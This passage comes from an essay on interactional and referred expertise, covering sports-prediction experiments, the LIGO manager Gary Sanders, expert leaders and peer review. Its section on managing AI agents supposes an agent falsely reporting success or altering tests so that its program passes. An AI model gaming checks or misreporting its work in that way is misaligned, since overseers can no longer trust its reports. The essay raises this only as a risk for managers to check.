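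Collins and Evans reply that they never required anyone to pass an Imitation Game. Most of their games compare groups, so the results are weak evidence about any individual. They worry mainly that an "interactional expertise lite" would let people without the necessary knowledge into technical debates, and they use the MMR parents to illustrate this. They agree that outsiders sometimes deserve a hearing, but think this is usually because those outsiders have contributory expertise of their own, as the Cumbrian sheep farmers did.

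Ten years earlier, Selinger and Mix had made the opposite complaint, that Collins's category was already too loose because it put activists, sociologists, critics, journalists and some science administrators on the same level. *Developing a Theoretical Scaffolding for Interactional Competence* proposes a separate term for humanists who work alongside scientists in laboratories, because these humanists aim to be conversant with the science, not to become experts in it. This part of the dispute is about classification, and the choice of label does not change how many flaws a reviewer misses.

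Plaisance and Kennedy's point about perspective matters for reliability when several people review the same work. Suppose a programmer misses 40% of the flaws in some code. If a second programmer has exactly the same blind spots, the pair will still miss 40%. An outsider who misses 60%, but whose misses are unrelated to the programmer's, would lower the joint miss rate to 24%, making her a more useful addition than the second programmer even though she misses more flaws on her own.

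The 2024 article describes such a case. Early primatologists, who were men, concentrated on species in which males dominate and treated the aggression they saw as typical of primates. When women entered the field, they studied other species and paid more attention to females, which undermined the generalisation. Collins and colleagues accept that the newcomers improved the science, but regard the case as exceptional because women in general could supply the missing perspective. Few people could supply the missing perspective on hill sheep. The women also became primatologists, so they are not an example of outsiders judging from talk alone.

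Letting more people object also increases false alarms. Plaisance and Kennedy worry mainly about problems that insiders miss, while Collins and Evans worry mainly about unfounded objections. A broad definition of interactional expertise could lead to fewer missed problems but more unfounded objections, and neither pair measures this trade-off.

### Evaluation as a practice of its own

The border between interactional and contributory expertise is no clearer. Collins, Evans and Weinel could not decide which side literary critics and peer reviewers belong on. The American Scientist review had already raised the similar question of whether the contributors to a discovery include technicians, critics who press scientists to modify their claims, and grant review panels.

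Goddiksen suggested that a contributory expert is someone whose contributions would entitle her to authorship of a scientific paper. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte find this promising because it fits Duarte's research on the study of past climates. Researchers in that field who interpret the data need its language and become authors, while technicians who wash sediment cores and prepare samples don't need the theory and don't become authors. But the rule might also admit managers of large projects, whose expertise is mainly interactional. It would presumably exclude a referee who finds a fatal error in a paper, even though that is a very useful contribution. Collins and colleagues said in 2024 that the border between contributory and interactional expertise can be fuzzy when the practice itself consists of language, and that fluent people can make technical judgements that others cannot, but this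 does not settle where the border lies.

One solution is to treat evaluation as a separate practice. A literary critic would then be a contributory expert in criticism and, if she has never written fiction, a special interactional expert in writing novels. This would change only the terminology if the ability to judge simply came from knowing the field. But if people get better at judging by doing it, then years spent writing code or talking to programmers are only indirect measures of a reviewer's ability. The number of pieces of code she has reviewed, and how often she found out that she was wrong, would be more informative.

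Feedback differs greatly between kinds of evaluation. A code reviewer can find out what she missed if somebody traces each failure back to the change she approved. A referee who learns only what the editor and the other referees decided can get better at agreeing with them without getting better at finding errors. A literary critic may have nothing to check a judgment against except the opinions of other readers. Evaluation could therefore be a practice in all three cases without making the evaluators equally reliable.

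Some of what evaluators learn may not transfer to AI-produced work either. Collins and colleagues list criteria gravitational-wave physicists used to judge each other's experimental results, including a colleague's honesty, past failures, psychological approach to experiment, nationality and the prestige of his university. Physicists use such judgements to settle technical disputes, and outsiders can learn to make them only by joining the community. Most of these criteria apply poorly to an AI system, as do an outsider's questions about someone's career and contacts. A physicist who relied heavily on these criteria might lose more of his advantage over an outsider than his technical knowledge would suggest.

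The case for treating evaluation as separate is weaker where practitioners constantly evaluate their own work. In his 25 years of writing code, McCreary must have spent a lot of time checking it, and each time a program failed, he had evidence that he had missed something. The manager who spent those years talking with programmers would have heard about many such failures, but none would have resulted from a judgement she had made.

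## What practice adds to judgement

In an imitation game, the non-practitioner has to produce convincing answers. Sports scientists have instead asked people who have watched a sport for years to judge it, alongside people who play. In experiments with basketball free throws, they could check each judgement against whether the shot went in, so they didn't need a panel of experts to decide who was right.

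### Predicting free throws

The best-known experiment is by Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues (2008), in *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players*. They tested ten professional players, ten "expert watchers" (five coaches and five sports journalists) and ten students who had never played. Both the players and the watchers spent seven or eight hours a week observing basketball.

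Everyone watched clips of a professional taking free throws, half of which missed. Each clip stopped at one of ten points, between 0.4 and 1.6 seconds after it began, and the viewer pressed a key for "in", "out" or "I don't know". The ball left the shooter's hand at 0.78 seconds, so viewers of the shorter clips could judge only from his body. The table gives the results across all clips; the last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

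| | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Correct when they made a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 66.7% | 3.8% | 29.5% | 95% |
| Coaches and journalists | 43.8% | 16.9% | 39.3% | 72% |
| Novices | 40.4% | 10.2% | 49.4% | 80% |

The players answered correctly 23 percentage points more often than the watchers, a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations. This is a large gap, but the estimate is imprecise because each group had just ten people. The watchers beat the novices by only three points, which could easily be chance.

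The watchers gave wrong answers more than four times as often as the players. They also seem to have been wrong more often than the novices, although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.066). Aglioti and colleagues suggest that the watchers, like the players, felt confident enough to predict from the shooter's body, but could not read it as well. A well-informed outsider who reviewed work with that kind of confidence would be more dangerous than a reviewer who admits she is guessing, because colleagues are unlikely to recheck what the outsider has confidently approved.

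Playing experience mattered most while the ball was still in the shooter's hands. By the longest clip, when the ball was very close to the basket, the watchers did as well as the players and almost nobody made mistakes. At that point the viewer is close to just checking the outcome, and playing experience hardly matters.

Some of the watchers had practised, since the coaches were all former players who had stopped about nine years earlier on average. Aglioti and colleagues did not report the coaches' results separately from the journalists', so nobody can tell whether having once played still helped the coaches. The players were also professionals, and people who already read movement unusually well may be more likely to reach that level.

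### Training people to play or to watch

In *Long- and short-term plastic modeling of action prediction abilities in volleyball*, Urgesi and colleagues (2012) got around this selection problem by assigning some adolescents to physical training and others to training by observation. Those who practised became better at predicting a serve from the server's body, while those who watched improved only at reading the flight of the ball.

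The researchers found the same division among adults. Both players and supporters were better than novices at predicting a serve from the first part of the ball's flight, but only players could do it from the server's movements. The adolescents' results are the strongest evidence here that doing something improves a person's judgement of it, because the adolescents had not chosen whether to play or watch. Their results also show that watching taught them something useful, which the basketball result might make one doubt.

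Williams and Davids (1995), in *Declarative knowledge in sport*, studied people closer to Collins's imaginary tennis expert in a wheelchair. They compared 12 highly skilled football players, 12 less skilled but experienced players, and 12 physically disabled spectators. The highly skilled players were best at anticipating play, followed by the less skilled players and then the spectators. The groups ranked in the same order at recalling structured scenes, but in a recognition test the less skilled players did no better than the spectators.

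Even fairly poor players anticipated better than people who had mostly watched. But practice alone does not explain the results, because the two groups of players also differed from each other. Williams and Davids concluded that a richer knowledge of the game is part of being skilled and does not simply come with experience. If the same is true of programming, years of practice may improve a mediocre programmer's reviewing less than the number of years suggests.

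### Watchers who match performers

Other experiments compare players of the same sport who have different roles. Paolini, Bazzini and colleagues (2023), in *Kicking in or kicking out?*, studied rugby, where only one or two players in a squad take the place kicks. Their final sample was 35 kickers, 26 players who did not kick and 64 people who did not play rugby. Each watched 144 clips that stopped a fifth of a second after the foot met the ball, and predicted whether the kick would succeed.

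Everyone found this very hard. The kickers had a d′ of 0.19, their teammates scored almost exactly zero and the non-players scored −0.16. For someone with no bias towards either answer, these scores correspond to about 54%, 50% and 47% correct. Paolini and colleagues write that the kickers outperformed their teammates overall, but the difference was not significant. The kickers did clearly better than their teammates, by 0.78 standard deviations, on clips filmed from behind the kicker.

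On those clips, players who had attempted more kicks predicted better, while the number of matches they had watched made no difference. This fits the view that practice matters more than watching. But the researchers chose those clips because the kickers had already done best on them, and the overall statistical model fell just short of significance.

In two other sports, experienced observers did as well as performers. *How to Trick Your Opponent*, a review of deception in sport, describes an experiment in which 50 handball field players, 25 goalkeepers and 50 novices judged whether a penalty taker was about to throw or was faking. The goalkeepers, who see many penalties but rarely take them, were as accurate as the field players, and both groups beat the novices.

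Dhaliwal (2025), in *Investigating visual and motor influences on action prediction of a volleyball set*, got a similar result with setters, who pass the ball up for a teammate to hit, and blockers, who guess where that pass will go. When the film stopped 60 milliseconds before the setter touched the ball, experts in both positions predicted the direction correctly about 65–70% of the time, compared with about 45–50% for intermediate players in the same positions. Although setting is the setters' own job, the expert setters did not differ overall from the expert blockers.

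Goalkeepers and volleyball blockers have to commit to a prediction, and they soon learn whether it was right. A goalkeeper who misreads a penalty concedes a goal, and a blocker who misreads a set jumps in the wrong place. A journalist also sees where the ball goes, but can watch for 20 years without making a prediction. But goalkeepers and blockers also play the sport and have presumably thrown or set a ball at some time, so they don't show that watching is enough for someone who has never played.

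### Judges who can perform the routine

Judging gymnastics is closer to the reviewer's job than predicting where a ball will go, because judges look for faults in a performance and apply written rules. *Embodied Cognition With and Without Mental Representations* describes an online test by Pizzera (2012) in which 58 regional judges rated 31 gymnasts performing a skill on the balance beam. Judges who could perform the skill themselves were more accurate than those who could not.

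The review *Gaze Behavior of Referees in Sport* describes a study in which Pizzera and colleagues asked 35 judges to assess vaults. Judges with higher licences were more accurate. Those who had performed the vault themselves looked at different parts of the gymnast's body from those who had not, but were no more accurate. The review also covers an older study in which four experienced judges made about 12 errors and three less experienced ones made about 21. A study of seven judges cannot establish much, but together with the vault results it suggests that practice at judging a skill may matter more than practice at performing it.

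*Action Quality Assessment Model Using Specialists' Gaze Location and Kinematics Data* reports that figure skating judges and skaters scored double axels equally accurately, and treats this as partial evidence that having done the jump matters. But everyone in the study had done it, so there was nobody without experience of the jump to compare them with. Even with that experience, both groups made larger errors on a video of the world's top skaters, perhaps because the skaters' reputations influenced them.

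### Simulation, feedback and exposure

The performers' advantage has three main explanations. The first is bodily simulation, in which the observer's brain runs through the movement as if preparing to make it. Someone who has practised the movement can do this more precisely. The second is feedback, since a player who has missed thousands of shots has learned which small differences lead to a miss. The third is exposure, because players may have seen more basketball, and from closer up.

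Aglioti and colleagues looked for signs of simulation in a second experiment. They sent magnetic pulses to the part of the viewer's brain that controls movement and measured how strongly muscles in the hand and forearm responded. In both players and watchers, the muscles responded more strongly during basketball shots than during football kicks. But only the players responded differently to missed and successful shots. This difference appeared at the moment the ball left the shooter's hand, and only in the muscle that moves the little finger. At that moment, the angle of the shooter's little finger was the only cue in his movements that separated misses from successful shots.

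This closely matches the simulation account, but it does not show that simulation made the players accurate. The viewers gave no answers during this experiment, and the players' muscles may have responded because they had already recognised a miss. A motor response also does not require practice, as *Motor Simulation without Motor Expertise* found in experienced dance spectators.

Research on dancers has a similar limit, because it found an effect of practice on brain activity, which does not tell us how well the dancers could judge a move. Calvo-Merino and colleagues (2006) used ballet moves that only men or only women perform, to separate the moves dancers had practised from those they had just seen. *Observation of Simple Intransitive Actions*, which summarises the experiment, reports that activity rose in brain areas involved in planning movement. Aglioti and colleagues cite the work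 as evidence that practising a move has an effect beyond visual familiarity with it.

A better test of simulation is to interfere with it. Mulligan, Lohse and Hodges (2015), in *An action-incongruent secondary task modulates prediction accuracy in experienced performers*, had people make a conflicting movement while they predicted. This changed the accuracy of experienced performers, which the researchers took as evidence for simulation. *Concurrent Imitative Movement During Action Observation Facilitates Accuracy of Outcome Prediction* reports that less skilled performers predicted better when they imitated the movement as they watched it. In both studies the observer's knowledge and past experience stayed the same and only the movement changed, so simulation probably contributes to prediction.

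Exposure is easier to test as an explanation. Aglioti and colleagues roughly matched their players and watchers for weekly hours, and the players still did much better. They also cite an experiment in which people who learned a new movement became better at recognising it by sight even when they could not see themselves practising, so more time spent looking cannot explain the improvement.

The role of feedback is the least clear, because practice usually provides feedback and bodily experience together. An experimenter could separate them by asking watchers to predict the result of every shot beforehand and showing the results to only half the watchers. Some learners could also practise shooting without finding out whether the ball went in. If feedback matters most, the watchers who see the results should improve more than the shooters who don't.

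Feedback from one's own errors does not always lead to sound judgement, though. *The Effect of Judgement Bias on Cue Utilization for Shot Prediction* describes studies in which basketball players were better than novices only at predicting successful shots. In one study, players were worse than novices at predicting their own misses, which can be compared to flaws in one's own work. A programmer may likewise too readily believe that her own code works, and reviewing an AI system's code would avoid that particular bias.

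### From movement to texts, designs and proofs

No one in these experiments judged a text, a design or a proof. The viewers in the basketball study had to decide from a clip of at most 1.6 seconds, whereas a code reviewer can reread a line, look up a function or run the program. The basketball watchers caught up when the clips were longer, but the longer clips also let them see where the ball was going. If Aglioti and colleagues had replayed the short clips in slow motion, they might have learned whether watchers need practice or just more time to look.

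Bodily simulation seems the least likely of the three mechanisms to carry over. A mathematician checking a proof may work through the steps in her head, and a programmer may trace what each line does, but a finger muscle's response is not evidence about either activity. Feedback carries over more easily, since a programmer learns about errors from code that fails, much as a basketball player does from a missed shot.

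The closest evidence on judging words comes from Arsal and colleagues' road-crossing experiment, in which blind judges scored higher than sighted specialists at spotting sighted people's imitations. Direct experience may therefore help people judge descriptions in words too, but the gap looks much smaller than in basketball, and the road-crossing judges were not looking for errors.

The volleyball training experiment would be fairly easy to adapt to programming. Researchers could divide people who have never programmed into three groups. One would write small programs, and another would spend the same number of hours reading code and discussing it with programmers. The third would review old changes with known faults, decide whether to approve each one, and then see what they had missed. Researchers could then count how many planted errors each group found in somebody else's code. If the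 third group did as well as the people who wrote programs, a manager could learn to review code from a project's past failures, without learning to write it.

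## Managers and referred expertise

The director of a large scientific project cannot retrain in every field she oversees. She still has to make technical decisions in fields where she has never done research, and the scientists who do that research have to accept her decisions. Collins and Sanders (2007), in *They give you the keys and say 'drive it!'*, describe this as a seemingly impossible task. Drawing on interviews with two project directors, they conclude that managers cope by using interactional expertise together with referred expertise, meaning expertise gained in one field and applied to managing or judging another.

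Interactional expertise explains part of this, but a project director has usually also spent years practising in another field, unlike the manager who has only talked to programmers. Gary Sanders, who co-wrote the 2007 paper, is the best-documented example. He had faced the problem it describes, so the paper is partly a successful manager's explanation of how people like him succeed.

### From particle physics to LIGO

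*Gary H. Sanders* (Cohen, 1998) records Sanders's account of his career, given four years after he became LIGO's project manager. He had trained as a particle physicist and spent more than two decades on accelerator experiments. One was a search for an extremely rare decay of a particle called the kaon. Ordinary events, perhaps a million times more common, could occasionally look like this decay, so much of the skill lay in making sure that an apparent discovery was not one of them.

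He also learned to manage. In the late 1980s he helped propose a $40 million neutrino experiment, and a government review panel spent several days examining its design, schedule and cost. The panel left the team's cost estimate unchanged, which was unusual, but the experiment was later dropped during the congressional budget process. He then managed a $500 million detector for the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant accelerator in Texas, with a department of 100 people and more than 1,000 collaborators. Congress cancelled the accelerator in 1993. The next year Barish, who had helped lead the detector project, took over LIGO and recruited him.

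Sanders was new to gravitational waves, but he and Barish soon decided that LIGO would be easier to build than the earlier detector. He admitted that this might sound like hubris, and that LIGO came closer to some physical limits. But the earlier detector had needed more systems beyond the state of the art, and he thought it was harder to manage, pay for and schedule. Someone who had spent their whole career in gravitational-wave physics could not have made that comparison, because the field had never built anything so large.

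Later events provide a loose check on Sanders's judgement. He expected all three LIGO instruments to reach their design sensitivity by the end of 2001, and LIGO began operating in August 2002. He had warned that noise was the hardest part to predict, which is close to the objection Collins put to Barish. Caltech dates the first detection of gravitational waves to September 2015, by an upgraded instrument whose early development Sanders had overseen. He had left LIGO 11 years earlier to manage the Thirty Meter Telescope. He took it from an early concept to a mature billion-dollar design before retiring at the start of 2021. The telescope's final location was still uncertain then, so nobody could test the design in use.

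Much of what Sanders told Cohen was about people. LIGO's engineers asked him only to make a decision whenever they brought him something ready for one. They felt that Vogt, the previous director, could not. Yet Los Alamos, the national laboratory where Sanders had worked, regarded Vogt as a star adviser on its oversight committee. Ronald Drever had probably contributed more of LIGO's techniques than anyone else, but Sanders thought he could not stop perfecting a design and build it. A manager who rated each man simply as good or bad would have either lost Drever's ideas or never finished the instrument.

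These readings contributed to the departure of about 20 of the original 30 or 40 members of LIGO, including Spero, whose arguments about noise Collins later borrowed. Sanders admitted that he never quite understood how to run the project successfully while making the original members feel like productive contributors. He may have been right that many of them did not suit a construction project, but a manager who cannot do the specialists' work depends on some of them to tell him when he is wrong.

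### Technical referred expertise and referred discrimination

The original table of expertises had a single category of referred expertise. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* gives the example of a physicist running a telescope project. Collins and colleagues later split the category in two, because such a physicist brings both technical knowledge and a feel for how scientists behave.

Technical referred expertise is specialist knowledge from one field applied in another. It requires at least interactional expertise in the new field, since the manager has to work out how the old knowledge applies there. Sanders's kaon experiment suggests how this could work. A physicist who has spent years asking what ordinary event could imitate a rare decay might ask the same about an apparent gravitational wave. To judge the answer, he would have to know how lasers and suspended mirrors produce noise,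 which particle physics would not have taught him.

This requirement separates technical referred expertise from what Collins and colleagues call deliverables. A laboratory may hire someone to solve a set of equations without telling him what they are for. The laboratory's own scientists then fit the solution into their work and take responsibility for it. A manager who uses technical referred expertise has to do the fitting himself.

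The need for emissaries between two fields can disappear. *Trading Zones Revisited* (2017) describes astrophysicists who joined gravitational-wave physics as emissaries from their old community and used their newly learned fluency to fit in. This role made sense only before the first detection, while the two fields were clearly distinct. The fields have since begun to merge, so an emissary will have less to do.

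Referred discrimination is the skill of judging specialists, learned in one field and applied in another. It requires no technical knowledge of the new field. Collins and colleagues give the example of scientists who champion a design. These scientists often claim stridently that rival ideas will not work, and that their own is simple and ready to use. A manager who has met many such scientists knows when to discount their claims.

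Invented figures show how discounting works. Suppose 40% of the designs a manager sees are ready to build. Champions call 95% of ready designs ready, but also 80% of unready ones. A champion's assurance therefore raises the chance that a design is ready from 40% to only 44%. A cautious engineer, who gives the same assurance for 70% of ready designs and 10% of unready ones, raises it to 82%. The manager should still listen to the champion, because if he says the design is not ready, the chance falls to 14%.

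The manager can do all this without understanding the design, but she has to know roughly how often each kind of person overclaims. If specialists in her new field are more cautious than those in her old one, she will discount sound claims. She also cannot choose between two equally strident champions who disagree. Nobody appears to have measured how often experienced managers discount the right claims, so the evidence for referred discrimination consists mostly of managers' accounts and plausible examples.

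Sanders once led a project that depended almost entirely on referred expertise. In 1994, before he joined LIGO, the director of Los Alamos asked him to investigate the laboratory's part in wartime radiation experiments on people. For eight months he led about 25 people, including doctors, physiologists and ethicists, though he told Cohen, "I don't know anything about biology". The director evidently believed that Sanders's skill at organising people would carry over, but that doesn't show that Sanders could have told when one of the doctors was wrong.

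Collins and Evans are unsure whether to call managers of technical projects special interactional experts or contributory experts who use referred expertise. They say the distinction does not matter very much, but it does matter to somebody hiring a manager. If managers rely mainly on fluency in the specialists' language, a good candidate is someone who has spent years talking with the specialists. If they rely mainly on referred expertise, it would be better to hire someone who has built something comparable in another field.

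A manager may also need to decide which specialists to consult, a task Collins and colleagues call technical formulation. After Chernobyl, government scientists treated the contamination of the Cumbrian fells as a problem about radioactive isotopes, soil and vegetation. They left out the sheep farmers, whose knowledge would have seemed relevant if the scientists had defined the problem as farming sheep on radioactive pasture. Even a manager who is good at judging the specialists she consults will not learn from them what only an absent specialist knows.

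### Judging the expert instead of the work

Referred discrimination comes from experience with specialists, but people without that experience also judge experts. Collins and Evans distinguish several ways they do this, which differ in how much the judge has to know.

Ubiquitous discrimination relies on the ordinary social skill people use to choose between politicians or salespeople. People using it judge an expert by demeanour and consistency. Jurors often have little else to go on. In *Experts*, Crease (2007) describes how each side in a trial produces expert witnesses who claim to speak for the scientific community and dismiss the other side's experts as hired guns. A calm, consistent witness can still be wrong, and lawyers have an incentive to choose witnesses who make a good impression. Collins and colleagues consider this kind of judgement too unreliable to count as a technical contribution.

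Local discrimination depends on knowing a particular institution or place. People who lived near the Sellafield nuclear plant, in north-west England, needed no nuclear physics to doubt official reassurances, because the plant had not been fully open with them before. But an institution that has concealed one problem may be telling the truth about the next. Local knowledge is more useful when it concerns the work in question, as when an employee discovers that a colleague has falsified data. Even then, outsiders can mistake normal scientific behaviour for misconduct. Collins and colleagues think this happened when people presented the "Climategate" emails between climate scientists as whistle-blowing.

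Downward discrimination means using a limited technical understanding to recognise someone who understands even less. A protester once argued that genetically modified crops would be radioactive because scientists had used radioactive markers to develop them. Rejecting this argument takes very little knowledge of science. The method can screen out people who know less than the judge, but it cannot rank two people who both know more. It also fails when the judge is wrong about who knows less, as the government scientists in Cumbria seem to have been about the farmers.

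Technical connoisseurship, the ability to judge a product through familiarity with using it, comes closer to judging the work itself. A householder who has never laid tiles may see that a tiler has laid her bathroom tiles unevenly. Collins and colleagues now extend the idea to people who influence the design of cars and computers by using them. However, a householder cannot see whether the tiler waterproofed the wall, so she may be very pleased with a bathroom that will soon leak.

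Managers often replace such impressions with formal criteria, which also have gaps. According to *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*, credentials exclude capable people without qualifications, and track records exclude people who are new to a debate. The Cumbrian farmers would have failed both criteria. The notes rank experience as the best criterion but accept that it does not guarantee competence.

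### Whether bosses who know the work do better

Research on "expert leaders" tests the broader claim that leaders do better when they know their organisation's core business. It starts from what the organisation does, while much writing on management concentrates on how leaders behave. On this view, general management skill is not enough to lead a hospital, and the leader also needs to understand medicine.

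Amanda Goodall, a management researcher, compared highly ranked American hospitals and found that those led by doctors had higher quality scores than those led by professional managers. This is a correlation at one point in time. Better hospitals may find it easier to recruit distinguished doctors as chief executives, and the doctors who reach such posts may be unusually capable people who would have managed well without a medical degree. The comparison also leaves out doctors who ran ordinary hospitals badly.

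Goodall, Kahn and Oswald studied professional basketball, where results are easier to measure, and found that teams won more often under coaches who had been outstanding players. Collins and Evans count sports coaches who never played as special interactional experts, so this study is about as close as management research comes to comparing people who have done the work with people who learned it through talk. But famous former players may get offers from better teams or attract better players, and statistical controls can only partly remove these advantages. Coaches also have to motivate and recruit, so a winning record does not show that a coach was better at spotting faults in someone's play.

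In surveys of American and British workers, Artz, Goodall and Oswald found that people were more satisfied with their jobs when their boss was competent at the work, for instance when he could do the employee's job himself. They also followed workers over time and found that satisfaction tended to rise when a supervisor's competence rose, even for workers who stayed in the same job. Comparing the same person's answers at different times deals with one selection problem but leaves another, because a worker who becomes happier for some other reason may start to think better of her boss. Job satisfaction also doesn't measure a boss's miss rate, since people may like a boss who understands their difficulties whether or not he finds their mistakes.

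Fortune's *Why bosses don't need to know all the answers* (2011) reports that Google's research on its own managers ranked technical expertise last of eight good behaviours. This is weaker evidence against expert bosses than it may seem. Technical expertise still made the list, and if nearly all of Google's managers were technically able, differences in ability could not explain much about which of them were good. The ranking might be very different at a company where half the managers had never written a program.

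The studies make it plausible that knowing the work helps a leader, but they do not show that it helps by improving her judgement of the work. To test that, researchers would have to give the same flawed proposals to managers who know the work and managers who don't, and count the errors each group found.

### Managing AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, such as writing and testing a program, with little supervision. Someone who directs several agents has a job like Sanders's, but she has fewer of the signs he used. When an official at the National Science Foundation told Sanders that the foundation wanted LIGO to work, he believed the man partly because he had known him for more than 20 years. An agent has no such history with its manager, and a confident tone in its reports is not evidence that its work is sound. Ubiquitous discrimination, already the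 least reliable way of judging people, is therefore even less useful for judging agents.

Referred discrimination carries over in part to judging AI agents. A manager who has learned to discount champions will be wary when an agent reports that everything works, but she learned this from people who had reputations and favourite ideas to defend. She needs new figures for how often the agent claims success when it has failed. These may be easier to get than for a person, because she can give an agent the same task a hundred times, but they may go out of date when the developer replaces the underlying model. Asking several agents that use the same model adds little if they share its blind spots.

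Managers can shift local discrimination to the company that makes the agent, judging it by how open it has been about earlier failures. Downward discrimination is still useful for catching elementary mistakes, but becomes less so as agents make fewer of them. Technical connoisseurship remains almost as useful as before, because a user can judge how a program behaves regardless of who or what wrote it.

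Technical referred expertise should carry over best, since it is applied to the work and does not depend on reading the worker. Sanders's question about imitations also applies to software. When an agent reports that its program has passed every test, a manager can ask what else could have produced that result. The tests may have been too easy, or the agent may have changed them. She needs to know enough about software to recognise a good answer, just as Sanders needed to learn about noise in LIGO. Technical formulation matters as much as before, since an agent's work may also need a specialist whom nobody has thought to consult.

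A manager of AI agents does not have to win their respect, as Sanders had to with people who resented the newcomers, because agents do not resign over a lack of appreciation. For the same reason, the finding that workers are happier under competent bosses gives little guidance on who should manage agents. But specialists who have to be persuaded can also refuse, which may protect a manager from her own mistakes, and she loses that protection when an agent carries out a poor instruction without objecting.

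A manager may also overrate a result because she directed the work. Stanford Graduate School of Business (1997) describes research in which people overvalued an advertisement when they believed it had been produced under closer supervision. The effect weakened when the researchers replaced words such as "supervisor" and "subordinate" with the language of teams. A manager who has corrected an agent's plan could make the same mistake about its code, so it would help to have someone who was not involved check it.

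## Peer review by close and distant experts

Peer review is the usual way for scientists to have their work checked by people who were not involved in it. A journal editor sends a manuscript to a few other researchers, and funding agencies do much the same with grant proposals. Nearly all reviewers have done research, but seldom on the exact question they are reviewing, so some are much closer to the work than others.

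Collins and Evans think reviewers rely mostly on interactional expertise because science is so specialised. Collins told Crease that reviewers, like managers, must make decisions in areas where they are not trained. A physicist who designs mirror suspensions might referee a paper on lasers, which she knows about mainly from conversation. Refereeing also consists mostly of reading and writing. Reviewers judge whether the methods and argument make the result plausible. They do not verify it by repeating the experiment or reanalysing the data, as Boudreau (2026) points out in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a synthesis of 52 experiments on peer review.

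Such a reviewer is still far from a special interactional expert, since she has done research and seen experiments fail. Studies of peer review therefore compare a fairly narrow range of judges, from specialists in a problem to accomplished scientists in other fields. We cannot infer from them how well someone who had only ever talked about science would do.

Researchers have mostly measured reviewers' judgement by agreement (whether reviewers reach the same verdict on the same work), prediction (whether the work they favour later succeeds, usually by attracting citations) or detection (whether they find errors known to be there). Reviewers can do well on the first two measures and badly on the third. Two reviewers with the same blind spot can both miss a paper's main error and reach the same verdict, and other scientists may cite the paper for years before anyone notices the error.

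### Knowledge and bias

Reviewers who work on the same problem as an applicant know more about it, but they may also want their own field to get the money. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, tried to separate these effects at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. She found that reviewers were better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. Their knowledge improved funding decisions slightly more than their bias worsened them, so an agency that insisted on impartial reviewers might fund worse research.

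Li measured how well reviewers' funding decisions predicted the citations that projects later received. The American Economic Association's *Do experts really know better?* includes a chart adapted from her paper, which shows that decisions tracked citations more closely when reviewers worked in closely related fields and had cited the applicant's work. But citations reflect fashion as well as merit, and someone immersed in a field should be good at guessing what her colleagues will cite. That skill is very close to Collins and Evans's minimum for interactional expertise, which is knowing which papers specialists take seriously.

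An invented example shows how knowledge can outweigh bias. Suppose half of all proposals deserve 8 points and half deserve 6, and an agency funds everything that scores above 7. An outsider has no bias, but her errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, so she funds 69% of the strong proposals and 31% of the weak ones. An insider's errors have a standard deviation of only 1 point, but he adds half a point to anything from his own field. He also funds 31% of the weak proposals from that field, but 93% of the strong ones. If he added 1.5 points instead, he would fund 69% of the weak proposals and make more mistakes overall than the outsider.

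In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested the effect of distance more directly by assigning reviewers to proposals at random. They ran a grant competition at an American medical school for research on endocrine (hormone-related) disease. The 142 reviewers were all successful researchers with an average of 101 publications, but only about a third had published on this kind of disease. Each scored 15 of the 150 proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them. Boudreau's team measured distance by comparing the keywords describing each proposal with those describing the reviewer's own papers.

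The closest evaluators gave scores about one point lower than the most distant ones. Scores rose steadily with distance but did not become more variable. If distance had only made evaluators less certain, their scores should have become more scattered without rising. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that most scientists can see a proposal's merits, but mainly specialists see its problems.

The researchers also considered whether close evaluators were marking down their rivals. If so, scores should have been especially low for proposals very near the evaluator's own work, or for close proposals that were also highly novel, but they found neither pattern. This makes rivalry less likely, but the experiment can't show that the lower scores were more accurate, because nobody knew how good the proposals were. The specialists could have been finding more real problems or raising more false alarms.

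The evidence that specialists ranked the proposals better is also indirect. When Boudreau and colleagues ranked the proposals using only the closest evaluators' scores, the average proposal moved by about 32 places out of 150. Removing some of the noise from the specialists' scores made their ranking differ even more from the wider group's, but only among the best proposals. Boudreau and colleagues interpret this as a sign that specialists notice subtle differences in quality, but a taste shared by specialists could produce the same pattern.

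Even if the specialists were right, a proposal reviewed by outsiders may gain most of a point over a competitor reviewed by specialists, for reasons unrelated to merit. Adding more outsiders would not remove this advantage, because they tend to err in the same direction.

Novel proposals also received lower scores, though the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth, and a little novelty raised scores. The researchers measured novelty by how many pairs of a proposal's keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. Specialists and outsiders penalized high novelty about equally. But highly novel research may fail more often, in which case some of the penalty was deserved.

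Closeness made reviewers more generous in Li's study and harsher in this one. A likely reason is that NIH committees knew who the applicants were and discussed the applications together, whereas the medical school hid the names and had evaluators work alone. If so, hiding names might reduce favouritism while still drawing on specialists' knowledge. But the two studies defined closeness differently, so this explanation is a guess.

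Reviewers' nationality can matter too. Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997) include a study of submissions to *Gastroenterology*. American reviewers recommended rejecting 35% of papers by American authors, while reviewers from elsewhere recommended rejecting 44%, but both groups treated foreign papers almost identically. Without an independent measure of the papers' quality, we can't tell whether the Americans were too lenient or the others too strict.

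### Agreement and later success

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has given some of its submissions to two committees to measure how much they agreed. The committees often disagreed about which papers to accept.

The overall rate of agreement in such an experiment can be misleading. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would still agree on 62.5% of decisions, mostly because both would reject the same papers. A more useful measure is the share of papers accepted by one committee that the other would also accept. This would be 25% if they chose at random and 100% if they always agreed.

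Agreement among grant reviewers is also low. Boudreau and colleagues cite earlier research in which it was sometimes barely better than chance. In their own experiment, differences between proposals accounted for only 26% of the variation in scores, and differences between evaluators for 19%. Journal reviewers' recommendations matched the editor's decision only 49% of the time in a study of 2,220 reviews in the 1997 abstracts, although editors also base their decisions on things other than the quality of the work.

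Reviewers can disagree and still be judging well. Boudreau argues that specialists notice different things, especially in work near the frontier of knowledge, because their training differs. A statistician and a surgeon might recommend rejecting different papers, each for a good reason.

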